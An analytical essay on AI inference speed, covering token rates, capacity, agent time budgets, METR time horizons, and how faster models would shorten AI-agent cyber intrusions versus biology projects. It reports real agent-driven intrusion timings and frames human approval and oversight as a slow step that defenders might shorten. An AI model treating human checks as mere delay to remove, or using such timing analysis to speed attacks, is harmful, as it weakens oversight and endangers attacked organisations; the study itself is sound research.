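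The 20-fold annual rate comes from extrapolating a single six-month jump to a full year. If no top model has become faster since August, measuring the same jump up to December lowers the rate to between six- and seven-fold. The rate depends as much on which models count as the strongest as on the dates. Windsurf described SWE-1.5 as a frontier-size model with nearly state-of-the-art coding ability. If it belongs among the strongest models, their top speed had reached 950 tokens per second by October 2025, and Ultrafast was slower than that at launch. Willison suspected that Windsurf had built SWE-1.5 on GLM, an open model, which is a reason not to count it among the strongest.

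A smooth curve is therefore a poor way to forecast the speed of a single copy. Standard speed has been flat enough that 50 to 100 tokens per second is a reasonable forecast for next year. Alderson thinks very good models could run at 500 or more in 2027 at reasonable prices, partly because new memory chips should more than double output speed. Providers could instead use those chips to serve larger batches, as they seem to have done before. The speed of the fastest service depends on which company next puts a top model on fast hardware, and such a move could multiply that speed by ten in a day.

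### Total capacity is a different number

Epoch AI publishes much larger and steadier growth figures, but they describe how many tokens all the world's chips could generate together. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, could generate between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second at the end of 2025, depending on prompt length. The estimate assumes every chip runs a model like Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow by a factor of 3.4 per year at a fixed model size.

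In that calculation, Epoch AI assumes that each user gets at least 35 tokens per second, so the result can't show whether copies are getting faster. The 3.4-fold growth could go entirely into running more copies. If each copy ran at exactly 35 tokens per second, the world's Blackwell chips could run between 14 million and almost 600 million copies at once.

In the article's simplified model of one rack, total output is a poor guide to the speed of a single copy. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, adding users raises the rack's output until about 870 people share it. Beyond that, the arithmetic units are fully busy, so total output stays the same and each user gets a smaller share. A rack with 1,740 users has the same total output as one with 870, but each copy runs half as fast.

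The newest figure comes from November 2026. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Li combined chip sales with an index that compares chips by their arithmetic, memory and links to other chips, as explained in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026). Faster memory and links also make a single copy faster, so some of the 4.6-fold gain could have gone into speed. Whether it did depends on how providers set their batch sizes, which can't be determined from chip sales.

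Faster copies help a project with a serial bottleneck much more than additional copies do. In the made-up job from earlier, 1,400 copies at baseline speed needed about 121 hours. With 4.6 times the capacity, running 6,440 copies at the old speed would save half an hour. If the same 1,400 copies could instead run 4.6 times as fast, the job would take about 42 hours.

Some hardware gains allow more copies to run, and others make each copy faster. Cerebras's November pairing allowed more copies, raising tokens per megawatt fivefold while the speed of each copy stayed the same. Nvidia's claim of up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt for its Rubin racks (Koparkar 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*) is also about total output. Ultrafast made each copy faster, but OpenAI has not said how many copies it can run at that speed.

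Capacity estimates are useful for counting copies, which matters to anyone worried about large numbers of agents, but they don't measure how long one chain of reasoning takes. Stewart (2026), in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion on the number of AI agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models.

A shortage of computing capacity may push providers to run more copies rather than faster ones. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing roughly tenfold per year, about three times as fast as supply, though it calls its estimates highly uncertain. A provider that can't serve everyone is less able to give one customer a nearly empty machine, unless that customer pays enough to replace the revenue from the others.

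### What an advertised speed leaves out

Most of the fast speeds in the record are maximums that sellers chose to publish. A figure like "up to 750" doesn't give the speed of a typical request, and speculative decoding alone makes speed vary with how predictable the text is. Speeds also change after launch. Both GPT-4-1106-preview and Anthropic's fast mode became slower.

Speedup ratios can be even less informative. In August 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot announced that its Kimi K2 model had become four times faster, going from 10 tokens per second to 40, which was still slow for a leading model. On the same day Cerebras published a demonstration in which Qwen3-Coder, at 2,000 tokens per second, was four times as fast as Claude Sonnet 4. If this were a ratio of token speeds, Sonnet 4 would have run at 500 tokens per second, about seven times the speed of its successor, Sonnet 4.5. The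 demonstration probably timed a whole task, including delays other than token generation.

Output speed also leaves out the wait before the first token, while the model processes the prompt. Suppose that wait is five seconds and the answer is 500 tokens long. The user has the whole answer after about 14 seconds at 54 tokens per second, and after about 6 seconds at 750. A 14-fold increase in output speed therefore delivers the answer only 2.5 times sooner. When Willison timed Google's DiffusionGemma in June 2026, it returned 2,409 tokens in 4.4 seconds, or nearly 550 per second. He reported "at least 500" because the 4.4 seconds covered the entire request, including the wait.

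Alderson notes that models now spend most of their time on reasoning that the user never sees. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning and then a 500-token answer at 54 tokens per second, the user waits just over three minutes before the answer begins. Dividing the length of the visible answer by the total time would make the model appear to write fewer than three tokens per second. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* therefore lists the time to the first token and the time to the first token of the answer separately. Hidden tokens belong in any estimate of a serial bottleneck because the model also has to write them one after another.

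Longer reasoning can also cancel the whole gain in speed. A model that generates tokens ten times as fast but uses ten times as many finishes no sooner. Koparkar cites data showing that agents use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request, which is slightly more than Ultrafast's 14-fold speedup. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a similar effect on prices. Tokens got cheaper, but reasoning models used so many more of them that the price of a finished task stopped falling.

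Since late 2023, standard speed has barely risen while models have started to write long chains of reasoning, so a difficult question may well take longer to answer today than it did then. A table of speeds alone therefore can't show whether projects are getting shorter. This doesn't save the bottleneck argument, though, because a newer model usually thinks longer to get better answers, and often because it is attempting something the older model couldn't do at all.

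### How fast is that compared with a person?

Steinhardt's essay contains one of the few early forecasts of serial speed that newer measurements can test. Steinhardt predicted that GPT2030, a hypothetical large model typical of 2030, would process words five times as fast as a person, with a range from half to 20 times human speed.

To compare a model with a person, the essay uses an estimate that people think at about 380 words per minute and assumes an average of 1.33 tokens per word, which gives 380 × 1.33 / 60, or 8.4 tokens per second. The forecast of five times human speed is therefore 42 tokens per second, with a range of 4 to 168. The human baseline is debatable. The forum post on speed and numbers discussed earlier used speech instead, at about 3 tokens per second, which makes every model look almost three times as fast relative to a person.

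| Service | Tokens per second | Multiple of thinking speed (8.4) | Multiple of speech (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, mid-2023 | 12 | 1.4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard, 2026 | 54 | 6.4 | 18 |
| Opus 4.6, fast mode, 2026 | 160 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast, 2026 | 750 | 89 | 250 |

Standard service had passed the central forecast by 2025, at least five years early, though it is still well within the range. Steinhardt chose five because he expected further speed to bring diminishing practical benefits, and that was a good guess about what most customers would get.

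The essay also predicted that a developer could run the model at 125 times human speed, or about 1,050 tokens per second, by paying five times as much for each unit of computation. Ultrafast reaches 71% of that speed, and Codex-Spark, a weaker model, exceeds it. Steinhardt expected the speed to come from spreading each multiplication over more chips, so that one copy running k² times as fast would replace k³ ordinary copies. Erdil found that delays between chips prevent this on Nvidia hardware, but Cerebras's wafers reached such speeds anyway.

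One of the essay's illustrations overstates how many fast copies its own rule allows. It says the developer could run 1.8 million copies at five times human speed, or a fifth as many (360,000) at 125 times human speed, each doing a year of work in three days. With k = 5, though, each fast copy replaces 125 ordinary ones, which leaves 14,400 copies. Together they produce a fifth of the original output, not five times as much. Even so, 14,400 workers who each finish a year of work in three days could do things that a much larger and slower group couldn't.

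These multiples compare how fast models and people produce words, not how fast they finish tasks. At 89 times human speed, a model could do eight hours of human thinking in about five and a half minutes, but only if it needs as many words as the person to reach the same result. Steinhardt suggests picturing a sped-up worker with an unfamiliar mix of skills rather than a sped-up human. A model may write thousands of tokens to count the objects in a picture that a person could count at a glance, yet finish in seconds a proof that would take the same person a week.

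## How much sooner does a whole task finish when tokens come faster?

When Cerebras ran one model at two speeds, the model finished a set of office tasks 5.6 times sooner with tokens that came up to 14 times faster. The speedup varies for other kinds of work, because agents also wait for programs, websites and people. By the estimates below, the same increase in token speed would let agents finish some data analysis about ten times sooner but would barely shorten automated machine-learning research.

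### Two tests by Cerebras

Cerebras, which makes the hardware behind Ultrafast, ran both tests itself in July 2026, and Er reported the results in the launch post. The more informative test compared GPT-5.6 Sol at standard speed and on Ultrafast using GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from paid knowledge work. Both runs used OpenAI's Codex as the agent software and a medium reasoning setting. The Ultrafast run finished 5.6 times faster, with no loss of quality.

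The other test used Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Sol on Ultrafast answered them all in 11 hours and 11 minutes, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took 78 hours and 27 minutes, with comparable accuracy. The test compared two different models, each running in its own maker's agent software. Sol on Ultrafast finished seven times as fast as Fable 5, though it writes tokens 11 times as fast. Sol may have written more tokens, or both models may have spent time on things other than writing them.

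The exam is also a poor test of a serial bottleneck, because no question depends on another. Seven copies of Fable 5 could have split the questions and finished in about the same time as one copy of Sol.

### Working backwards from 5.6

The GDPval result gives a rough estimate of how much of the original time went into writing tokens. Let g be that share, k the factor by which tokens come faster, and E the end-to-end speedup, the factor by which the whole task's duration falls. If everything else takes as long as before, Amdahl's law gives

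E = 1 / ((1 − g) + g/k)

and solving for g gives

g = (1 − 1/E) / (1 − 1/k)

With E = 5.6 and k = 14, g is 0.821/0.929, or about 88%. In a job that took 100 minutes at standard speed, writing tokens would have taken about 88.5 minutes and everything else 11.5 minutes. Ultrafast cuts the writing to 6.3 minutes, for a total of just under 18 minutes. Even if tokens were instant, the other 11.5 minutes would remain, so the job could not run more than about 8.7 times faster.

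The estimate depends on k, and OpenAI says only that Ultrafast is "up to" 14 times as fast. If the real speedup was smaller, writing tokens must have taken up a larger share of the original time.

| Real gain in token speed | Share of original time spent writing tokens | Speedup with instant tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 14 times | 88% | 8.7 |
| 12 times | 90% | 9.6 |
| 10 times | 91% | 11.5 |
| 8 times | 94% | 16 |
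| 6 times | 99% | 70 |

The 88% and the ceiling of 8.7 are therefore lower bounds, provided that both runs wrote about the same number of tokens and the rest of the work took equally long. If Cerebras's hardware also shortened other delays, such as the time spent reading prompts, the 88% includes some of that time too.

### Where agents spend their time

An agent works in a loop. The model writes a tool call, which is an instruction such as "run these tests" or "fetch this page". A program called the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model reads the result and decides what to do next. Four studies from 2026 timed this loop.

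Yuan, Nayak and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude Code agent with two open models, Gemma and Qwen, on five benchmarks (*Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, 2026). Choi, Park and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash for coding, web search and questions about a local collection of documents (*Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, 2026). Chang, Zhou and colleagues measured ten agent applications and found that tools and environments took at least as much time as the model in five of them (*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, 2026). Zhu, Jacob and colleagues analysed logs of about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for everyday work (*TraceLab*, 2026).

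The speedups in the table are calculated from the measured shares, assuming all of the model's time shrinks by the same factor.

| Kind of work | Share of time spent in the model | Speedup with tokens 14 times faster | Speedup with instant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis (Gemma and Qwen) | 96–98% | 9–11 | 25–50 |
| GDPval (inferred above) | 88% | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| Software engineering benchmark (Gemma and Qwen) | at least 82% | at least 4.2 | at least 5.6 |
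| Coding benchmarks (Gemini 3 Flash) | 61% | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Developers' everyday coding (Claude Code and Codex) | 41% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Web search (Gemini 3 Flash) | about 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Questions about local documents (Gemini 3 Flash) | 38% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Operating a desktop computer | under 30% | at most 1.4 | at most 1.4 |
| Automated machine-learning research | at most 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In the last row, running the experiments took 90% of the time.

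These shares depend on the setup as well as the kind of work. Yuan and colleagues' server produced only about 30 tokens per second for each request, which raises the model's share of the time. At 60 tokens per second, its share for software engineering would have been about 70% instead of 82%. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, they found that tools took at most 17.6% of the time, but *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) measured 48% with a different agent. *AgentCgroup* (2026) also counted the time to start the agent and its isolated workspace, which was 31% to 48% of the total time for coding tasks that lasted minutes.

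The figures conflict most for agents that operate a computer. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that one agent spent 76% to 96% of its time on calls to large models for planning and reflection. Chang and colleagues found that the simulated desktop took over 70% of the time. The earlier agent, in *OSWorld-Human*, made long planning and reflection calls at each step and could need more than 40 minutes for one task, so it had much more model time that faster tokens could cut.

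Tool time is also spread unevenly, and averages don't show this. The median request in Zhu and colleagues' logs took 38 seconds, and the median time spent on tools was 0.3 seconds. But the 4% of tool calls that took longer than a minute accounted for 85% of tool time. Faster tokens would therefore speed up the typical request a lot but barely shorten the few that run a long test suite. Web tools follow a similar pattern. *SPORK* (2026) found a median wait of 1.2 seconds on a benchmark of difficult web searches, but one call in twenty took 70 seconds or more.

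The table leaves out the time agents wait for people. In the developers' logs, 92% of session time passed between the end of one answer and the developer's next message, and the model was generating for 3.3%. Generating tokens instantly would have shortened those sessions by about 3%. Some of the gaps were nights and weekends, but when the researchers capped each gap at an hour, waiting for people still took up 64% of the time.

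### Delays that fast tokens expose

"Time spent in the model" also includes the wait for the first token. Zhu and colleagues estimated that Codex waited 3.1 seconds for the first token at each step and then wrote about 61 tokens per second. The median step was 184 tokens, which takes 3 seconds to write. If writing became 14 times faster but the wait stayed the same, that step would take 3.3 seconds instead of 6.1, which is less than twice as fast. Some of the speedups in the table are therefore too high.

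OpenAI ran into this problem when it prepared GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. Yu and Nathan (2026) explain in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that earlier flagship models wrote about 65 tokens per second, slowly enough to hide the delays in OpenAI's own servers. At nearly 1,000 tokens per second, those delays became the bottleneck. The servers reprocessed the whole conversation each time an agent returned a tool result. OpenAI switched to a connection that stays open and carries only what is new. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) reports 80% less overhead per round trip between the user's computer and the server.

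According to OpenAI's *WebSocket mode* documentation, the new connection makes agents up to about 40% faster on jobs with at least 20 tool calls. InfoQ reports that Cline, which makes a coding agent, measured gains of about 15% on simple tasks and 39% on complex ones. These gains didn't require a better model or a new chip, so someone estimating how fast an agent could run shouldn't treat today's network delays as fixed.

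Faster tokens can also make tools slower. Choi and colleagues replayed several coding agents side by side and varied how quickly the model responded. Tripling the response speed made tasks finish 2.6 times as fast when the tools had eight processor cores, but only 1.5 times as fast when they had two, because the faster agents ran their tests at the same time and had to share the cores. Buying more processors solves this, but only if someone notices that the tools have become the bottleneck.

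### How agents shorten the waiting

An agent can make several tool calls at once. *TomasuLLM* (2026) approximates the duration of an agent's work as

T = sum over turns of (model time + longest tool call in that turn)

Three page fetches that need 2, 3 and 10 seconds take 10 seconds in total when the agent launches them together, and 15 when it makes them one by one. *W&D* (2026) reports that an agent that makes several calls at once also needs fewer turns. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark in which the environment keeps changing while the agent works, parallel calls cut the average time of GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting by 435 seconds on one set of tasks. But calls can run in parallel only if they don't depend on one another, and agents don't often make them that way. Zhu and colleagues counted an average of 1.2 tool calls per step.

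The harness can also start a tool before the model calls it. This works like speculative decoding, with tool calls in place of tokens. While the main model is still generating its reasoning, a predictor that uses little compute guesses the next call and the harness runs it. If the guess is right, the result is ready when the model makes the call. Otherwise, the harness discards the result.

In *Speculative Macro Commit for Faster Tool-Using Agents*, Liu and Kundu (2026) let a small model run a chain of guessed actions on an isolated copy of the environment. When the large model's next call matches the first guess, the system accepts the whole chain. This took 18.6% less time than running every step in order on one benchmark and 44.9% less on another, where the agent also completed slightly fewer tasks. Unlike speculative decoding, the system checks only the first action of a chain, so it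 can accept a bad later step.

Agents can safely act on a guess about the next step only if the action has no side effects, because an email sent on a wrong guess can't be taken back. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) therefore limits early runs to operations such as fetching a page or querying a database.

The model can also use the time it spends waiting for tools. In *Second Thought* (2026), an agent keeps reasoning while its tools run, which cut the median task time from 257 seconds to 229. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) reports time savings of at least 10% per turn and finds that they depend on how slow the tools are, how accurately the tool calls are predicted and how long the model takes to generate text.

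Because of that last condition, these gains don't simply multiply with the gains from faster tokens. Suppose a turn consists of 10 seconds of writing and a 5-second tool call. If the harness always guesses the call early enough for the tool to finish during the writing, the turn takes 10 seconds instead of 15, which is 1.5 times as fast. With tokens 14 times faster, the writing takes 0.7 seconds, so most of the tool call runs after the writing ends. The turn then takes 5 seconds instead of 5.7, only 1.14 times as fast. Guessing several steps ahead would recover some of the difference.

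Storing search results can also save time, whatever the model's speed. In one commercial search service, Chang and colleagues found that 27% of the distinct queries accounted for two thirds of all search calls. Storing the results saved 19% of total search time.

### Using speed to think longer

A faster copy can also think more in the same time. Suppose an agent has ten minutes, and its tools need four of them. In the remaining six, Sol can write about 19,000 tokens at its standard 54 per second, or 270,000 at 750 per second. The agent can do 14 times as much thinking, although the same job would finish much less than 14 times sooner. This applies Gustafson's point about larger problems to speed. The agent gets the full increase only if the extra thinking doesn't require more tool use.

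*Gaia2* includes time-limited tasks and calculates how well models would do on them if generating text took no time. Those scores were far higher than the models achieved at their real speeds, even with parallel tool calls. The paper attributes the gap mainly to the models' weakness at sequential reasoning and planning over time, but slow generation must explain at least part of it.

Reasoning before acting can also save work. On a data analytics benchmark, Yuan and colleagues' Gemma model needed an average of 18 turns per task with reasoning and 109 without it. Without reasoning, it kept attempting edits even though 95% of its 2,757 attempts failed, and generating tokens faster would not have prevented those failures.

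Longer runs, however, weren't more successful. On a general assistant benchmark, Qwen with reasoning built up about 65,000 tokens of context on average when it failed and about 46,000 when it succeeded. A long run is therefore no sign of progress, but the gap doesn't show that longer thinking hurts, because hard tasks take longer and fail more often, and each failure adds error messages to the context.

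Faster inference also does not help an agent that gives up too early. METR's researchers read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 model and classed 16 as cases where the agent did this. Speed improves results when each new thought builds on the last, as in the puzzle about linked points, but helps little when a model keeps revising the same answer.

### What METR's time horizons measure

People sometimes take METR's best-known measurements as evidence of how long agents work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that the model completes half the time. They paid professionals to do the tasks, recorded their times, and fitted

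chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the chance is one half. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, which means that it completed about half of the tasks that take a person 110 minutes. How long o3 itself took doesn't enter the formula.

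METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone or how long it needs for a task. It adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but it publishes no exact times because these vary greatly with the provider and the setup. METR attributes much of this speed advantage to agents taking fewer actions, since they often write a program in one go and need to look up fewer things. Many also write code much faster than people do.

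The comparison is with people new to the project. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. An agent several times faster than a contractor may therefore be no faster than an expert who knows the code.

METR's tasks are relevant to serial bottlenecks because METR leaves out work that people could easily split up. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals the next problem.

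Tenfold increases in human task time aren't all equally hard for models, either. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks. In May 2026, METR added a notice that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

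A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human 16 hours, so reading it as agent time makes a project look slower than it is. Suppose an agent is four times as fast as a contractor, an illustrative figure in line with METR's "several times". It would finish a 16-hour task in 4 hours at standard speed. With tokens 14 times faster, the same task would take 1.7 to 2.5 hours, based on the table's shares for coding.

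## Which sequential steps of dangerous projects does faster inference shorten?

Faster inference shortens the steps in which a model reads results and decides what to do next. Steps that wait for another program, a person or a physical process take about as long as before. Much faster inference could make a computer intrusion several times faster, because most of the work is reading and deciding. It would save a few percent of the time in a biological project, where most of the time is spent waiting for material.

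### What sets the pace of each step

The formula for a job's length had a single term, X, for all external waiting. For dangerous projects it helps to split X by what the project is waiting for, because some waits are much easier to remove than others.

| What sets the pace | Harmless example | Do faster tokens shorten it? | What else could shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning | Working out from an error message why a program crashed | Yes | Reasoning in fewer tokens |
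| Other computation | Simulating the wind on a bridge, moment by moment | No | Faster chips or a better program |
| Human decisions | A manager approving a purchase | No | Letting the agent decide |
| Physical or biological processes | Seedlings growing | No | Different methods, up to a limit |

A faster model can still shorten the last three indirectly. For instance, it could use its extra thinking time to write a more efficient simulation or plan an experiment that needs fewer repeats.

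Waiting for human decisions is the easiest delay to remove. Once a manager lets an AI agent spend up to $500 without asking, an approval that took a day becomes a few seconds of the model's reasoning. Delegation doesn't shorten the time seedlings take to grow.

### An intrusion and a biology project

During an intrusion, an attacker sends a command to someone else's computer, reads the result and picks the next command. Most commands finish quickly. Extra copies of an AI can explore many computers at once, but each choice along a given path depends on the earlier results.

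Biologists spend much more of their time waiting. Blekhman points out in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that they have to culture cells, ship samples, queue for sequencing machines and breed mice over many months. Some experiments give no useful results until the animals have aged.

The table compares two made-up projects, one of 100 hours and one of 100 weeks.

| | Intrusion (hours) | Biology project (weeks) |
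|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | 80 | 5 |
| Other computation | 10 | 5 |
| Human decisions | 10 | 10 |
| Physical and biological waiting | 0 | 80 |
| **Total** | **100** | **100** |
| Total with tokens 14 times faster | 26 | 95.4 |
| Total with instant tokens | 20 | 95 |

The 5 weeks of reasoning follow an example of Blekhman's, in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a research project.

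Faster inference saves the biology project 4.6 weeks, about ten times the 74 hours it saves the intrusion. But the saving matters only if it lets a project meet a deadline it would otherwise miss. Defenders who need two days to notice and react would stop the 100-hour intrusion but not the 26-hour one. Authorities who need six months to react to the biology project have plenty of time either way.

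The intrusion's total time depends heavily on the assumed shares. In the measurements from the previous section, agents working at a command line spent between half and four fifths of their time on model inference. If that share were half, the intrusion would take 54 hours instead of 26. Waits for the first token of each reply could also limit the gain. If they took up half of the 80 hours and did not get shorter, the intrusion would take 63 hours.

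The total time for biology work can also shrink, but for reasons other than faster inference. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco startup that announced it could go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design was only one of the six parts of its platform. The company saved time by building its own animal facility, getting protocols approved in advance and keeping veterinarians on standby.

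Blekhman's list of delays also includes grant decisions, ethics approvals and peer review, which can each take many months. A group working in secret would skip these, so the usual length of a legitimate project overstates how long a covert one would take. A bottleneck argument about biology should count only the delays that nobody can skip.

Faster inference could save more time by improving plans than by producing them sooner. Suppose the 80 weeks of waiting are eight rounds of experiments, each lasting ten weeks and depending on the one before. A model that used its speed to think more between rounds, and so avoided two of them, would save 20 weeks, more than four times what the faster tokens save directly. Whether extra thinking can do that depends on how much of what the experiments reveal could be worked out by reasoning alone.

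### What investigators have timed

Between July and September 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked more than ten real intrusion campaigns in which AI agents did much of the work (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*). In intrusions that investigators timed, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was in control and 1.4 seconds once an agent took over (Faisal, 2026, *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*).

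A 17-fold drop in the typical gap doesn't mean the whole intrusion went 17 times faster. The table shows the average time per action in two of those campaigns and in two other cases. *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) gives the figures for an intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The last row comes from a decoy server that Amazon's cloud division set up to attract attackers (Faisal, 2026, *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*).

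| Case | Actions | Time | Average per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, shorter campaign | about 800 | 140 minutes of activity over two days | 10.5 seconds |
| Unit 42, longer campaign | over 8,000 | 12 days | under 130 seconds |
| Hugging Face | about 17,600 | 4.5 days | 22 seconds |
| Amazon's decoy | 94 | 12.7 minutes | 8 seconds |

All four averages are far above the median of 1.4 seconds. If that median applies to the shorter Unit 42 campaign, 800 gaps of 1.4 seconds would add up to only 19 of the 140 minutes, so most of the time would have gone into a minority of long gaps. Faster token generation would shorten those gaps if the model was thinking, but not if it was waiting for a slow command or for instructions. The totals don't show how much time went to each.

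The estimated speedups are larger for whole intrusions. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who used AI agents to breach a company's network. The breach took less than ten hours, according to *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026), and Lorica gives an estimate of roughly two weeks for human operators. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a lone attacker finished a cloud attack in 72 hours that would normally have taken weeks. CrowdStrike, another security company, tracked 26 attackers using agents within 30 days and said that they run full intrusions in minutes, according to *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026).

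These figures compare agents with people, so they measure the effect of replacing a human operator, not the effect of faster inference. Two weeks of one person's work is about 80 hours. An agent that finishes it in ten hours is eight times faster in working time but 34 times faster in calendar time, because it doesn't stop to sleep. The estimates of "weeks" come from companies that sell protection against these attacks.

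The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has come to a similar but more measured view. In November 2026 it reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC found that the agents worked faster than human attackers without such tools, searched more exhaustively, learned immediately from their failures and cost little to run. But they exploited no new weaknesses and gave a typical attacker no new capability. They were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might be stealthier. Ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

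This is a problem for an inability argument that depends on novelty. A test of whether a model can discover new kinds of attack would have given no warning of this rise, because the attackers used familiar methods faster and more often.

### Acting before the other side responds

An intrusion only has to finish before the defenders respond. Military and security writers often describe this as a race between two loops of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Control Risks, a consultancy, argues in *The agentic shift* that AI agents give one side an advantage in this race.

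Gwern argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that a small lead in speed can give a disproportionate edge in an adversarial setting. The argument starts from control theory, where speed, precision and intelligence can partly substitute for one another. A trader who is a nanosecond faster may win most of the trades and push a rival from profit into loss. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every game of rock-paper-scissors by waiting to see what the other player is throwing. Gwern accepts that substituting speed for intelligence may become unfavourable at the extremes, since a somewhat smarter controller can make up for a lot of lost speed.

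A small lead has a disproportionate effect in these contests because it is enough to win the whole round, and a larger lead wins nothing more. An intrusion works similarly only when the attack and the response take about the same time.

Defenders can also buy faster inference. OpenAI's engineers already use Ultrafast for incident response, which covers outages and faults as well as attacks. OpenAI says the engineers remain responsible for judgement and for deploying any fix.

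That remaining step can decide whether an attack succeeds. Suppose an attack takes ten hours, nine of them model reasoning. Defenders notice it at the start and need eight hours to stop it, six for a model to analyze it and two for a person to approve shutting down part of the network.

| Who has tokens 14 times faster | Attack finishes after | Defence finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 hours | 8 hours |
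| Attacker only | 1.6 hours | 8 hours |
| Defender only | 10 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Both | 1.6 hours | 2.4 hours |
| Both, and approval takes half an hour | 1.6 hours | 0.9 hours |

When inference speeds up equally for both sides, the defenders go from winning to losing, because they spend more of their time waiting for something that faster inference doesn't shorten. They win again once they cut the approval time to half an hour.

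There are reasons to expect defenders to wait longer than attackers. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports an argument by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, that attackers get a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or doesn't, and automated tools handle such signals well. Defensive work often gives no clear sign of success. Defenders also act on the live systems they are trying to protect, so a bad patch can cause the outage they wanted to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and be accountable for it.

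Even so, defenders can make some of those decisions in advance. The NCSC suggests judging each kind of automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* describes an electricity grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, while the regulatory procedures take minutes or longer. The operators can only meet that deadline by deciding beforehand when the equipment may act alone. The NCSC is building a national system of defensive agents called Cyber Shield, but Chismon doesn't think such agents are ready for anyone to rely on.

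Defenders also have time before an attack starts. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying that AI lets people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. However, *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, points out that an attacker can concentrate on the weakest point while defenders have to protect everything. Fixing a flaw in the source code helps only the organisations that install the update, and installation often has to wait for a person.

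The fastest service for top models currently favours defenders, since OpenAI chooses who gets Ultrafast. The NCSC found that attackers were mostly using cheap open models or resold access. Defenders would lose that advantage if attackers got stolen or resold access to a fast tier, or if a good enough open model were publicly available at high speed.

### When people are the slow step

Jacky Liang's model in *The Novelty Bottleneck* gives a way to work out how much people hold a fast agent back. It treats a task as a series of E decisions. A share ν of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably guess what the person wants and the person has to specify it. People also spend time checking the output, correcting errors and dividing up the work. Each of these costs grows in proportion to the task, so total human effort is

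H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

where c_v, c_c and c_d are the average costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing. Better agents make these terms smaller, but a task twice as long still needs twice as much human effort unless all four are zero.

Under the same model, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 36.6% of the time. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch above 80%, a person has to check at least every 22 steps. At the agents' median pace of 1.4 seconds per command, 22 steps take 31 seconds. If each check takes a minute, checking takes two thirds of the total time, and making the agent 14 times as fast would speed up the whole process only about 1.5 times.

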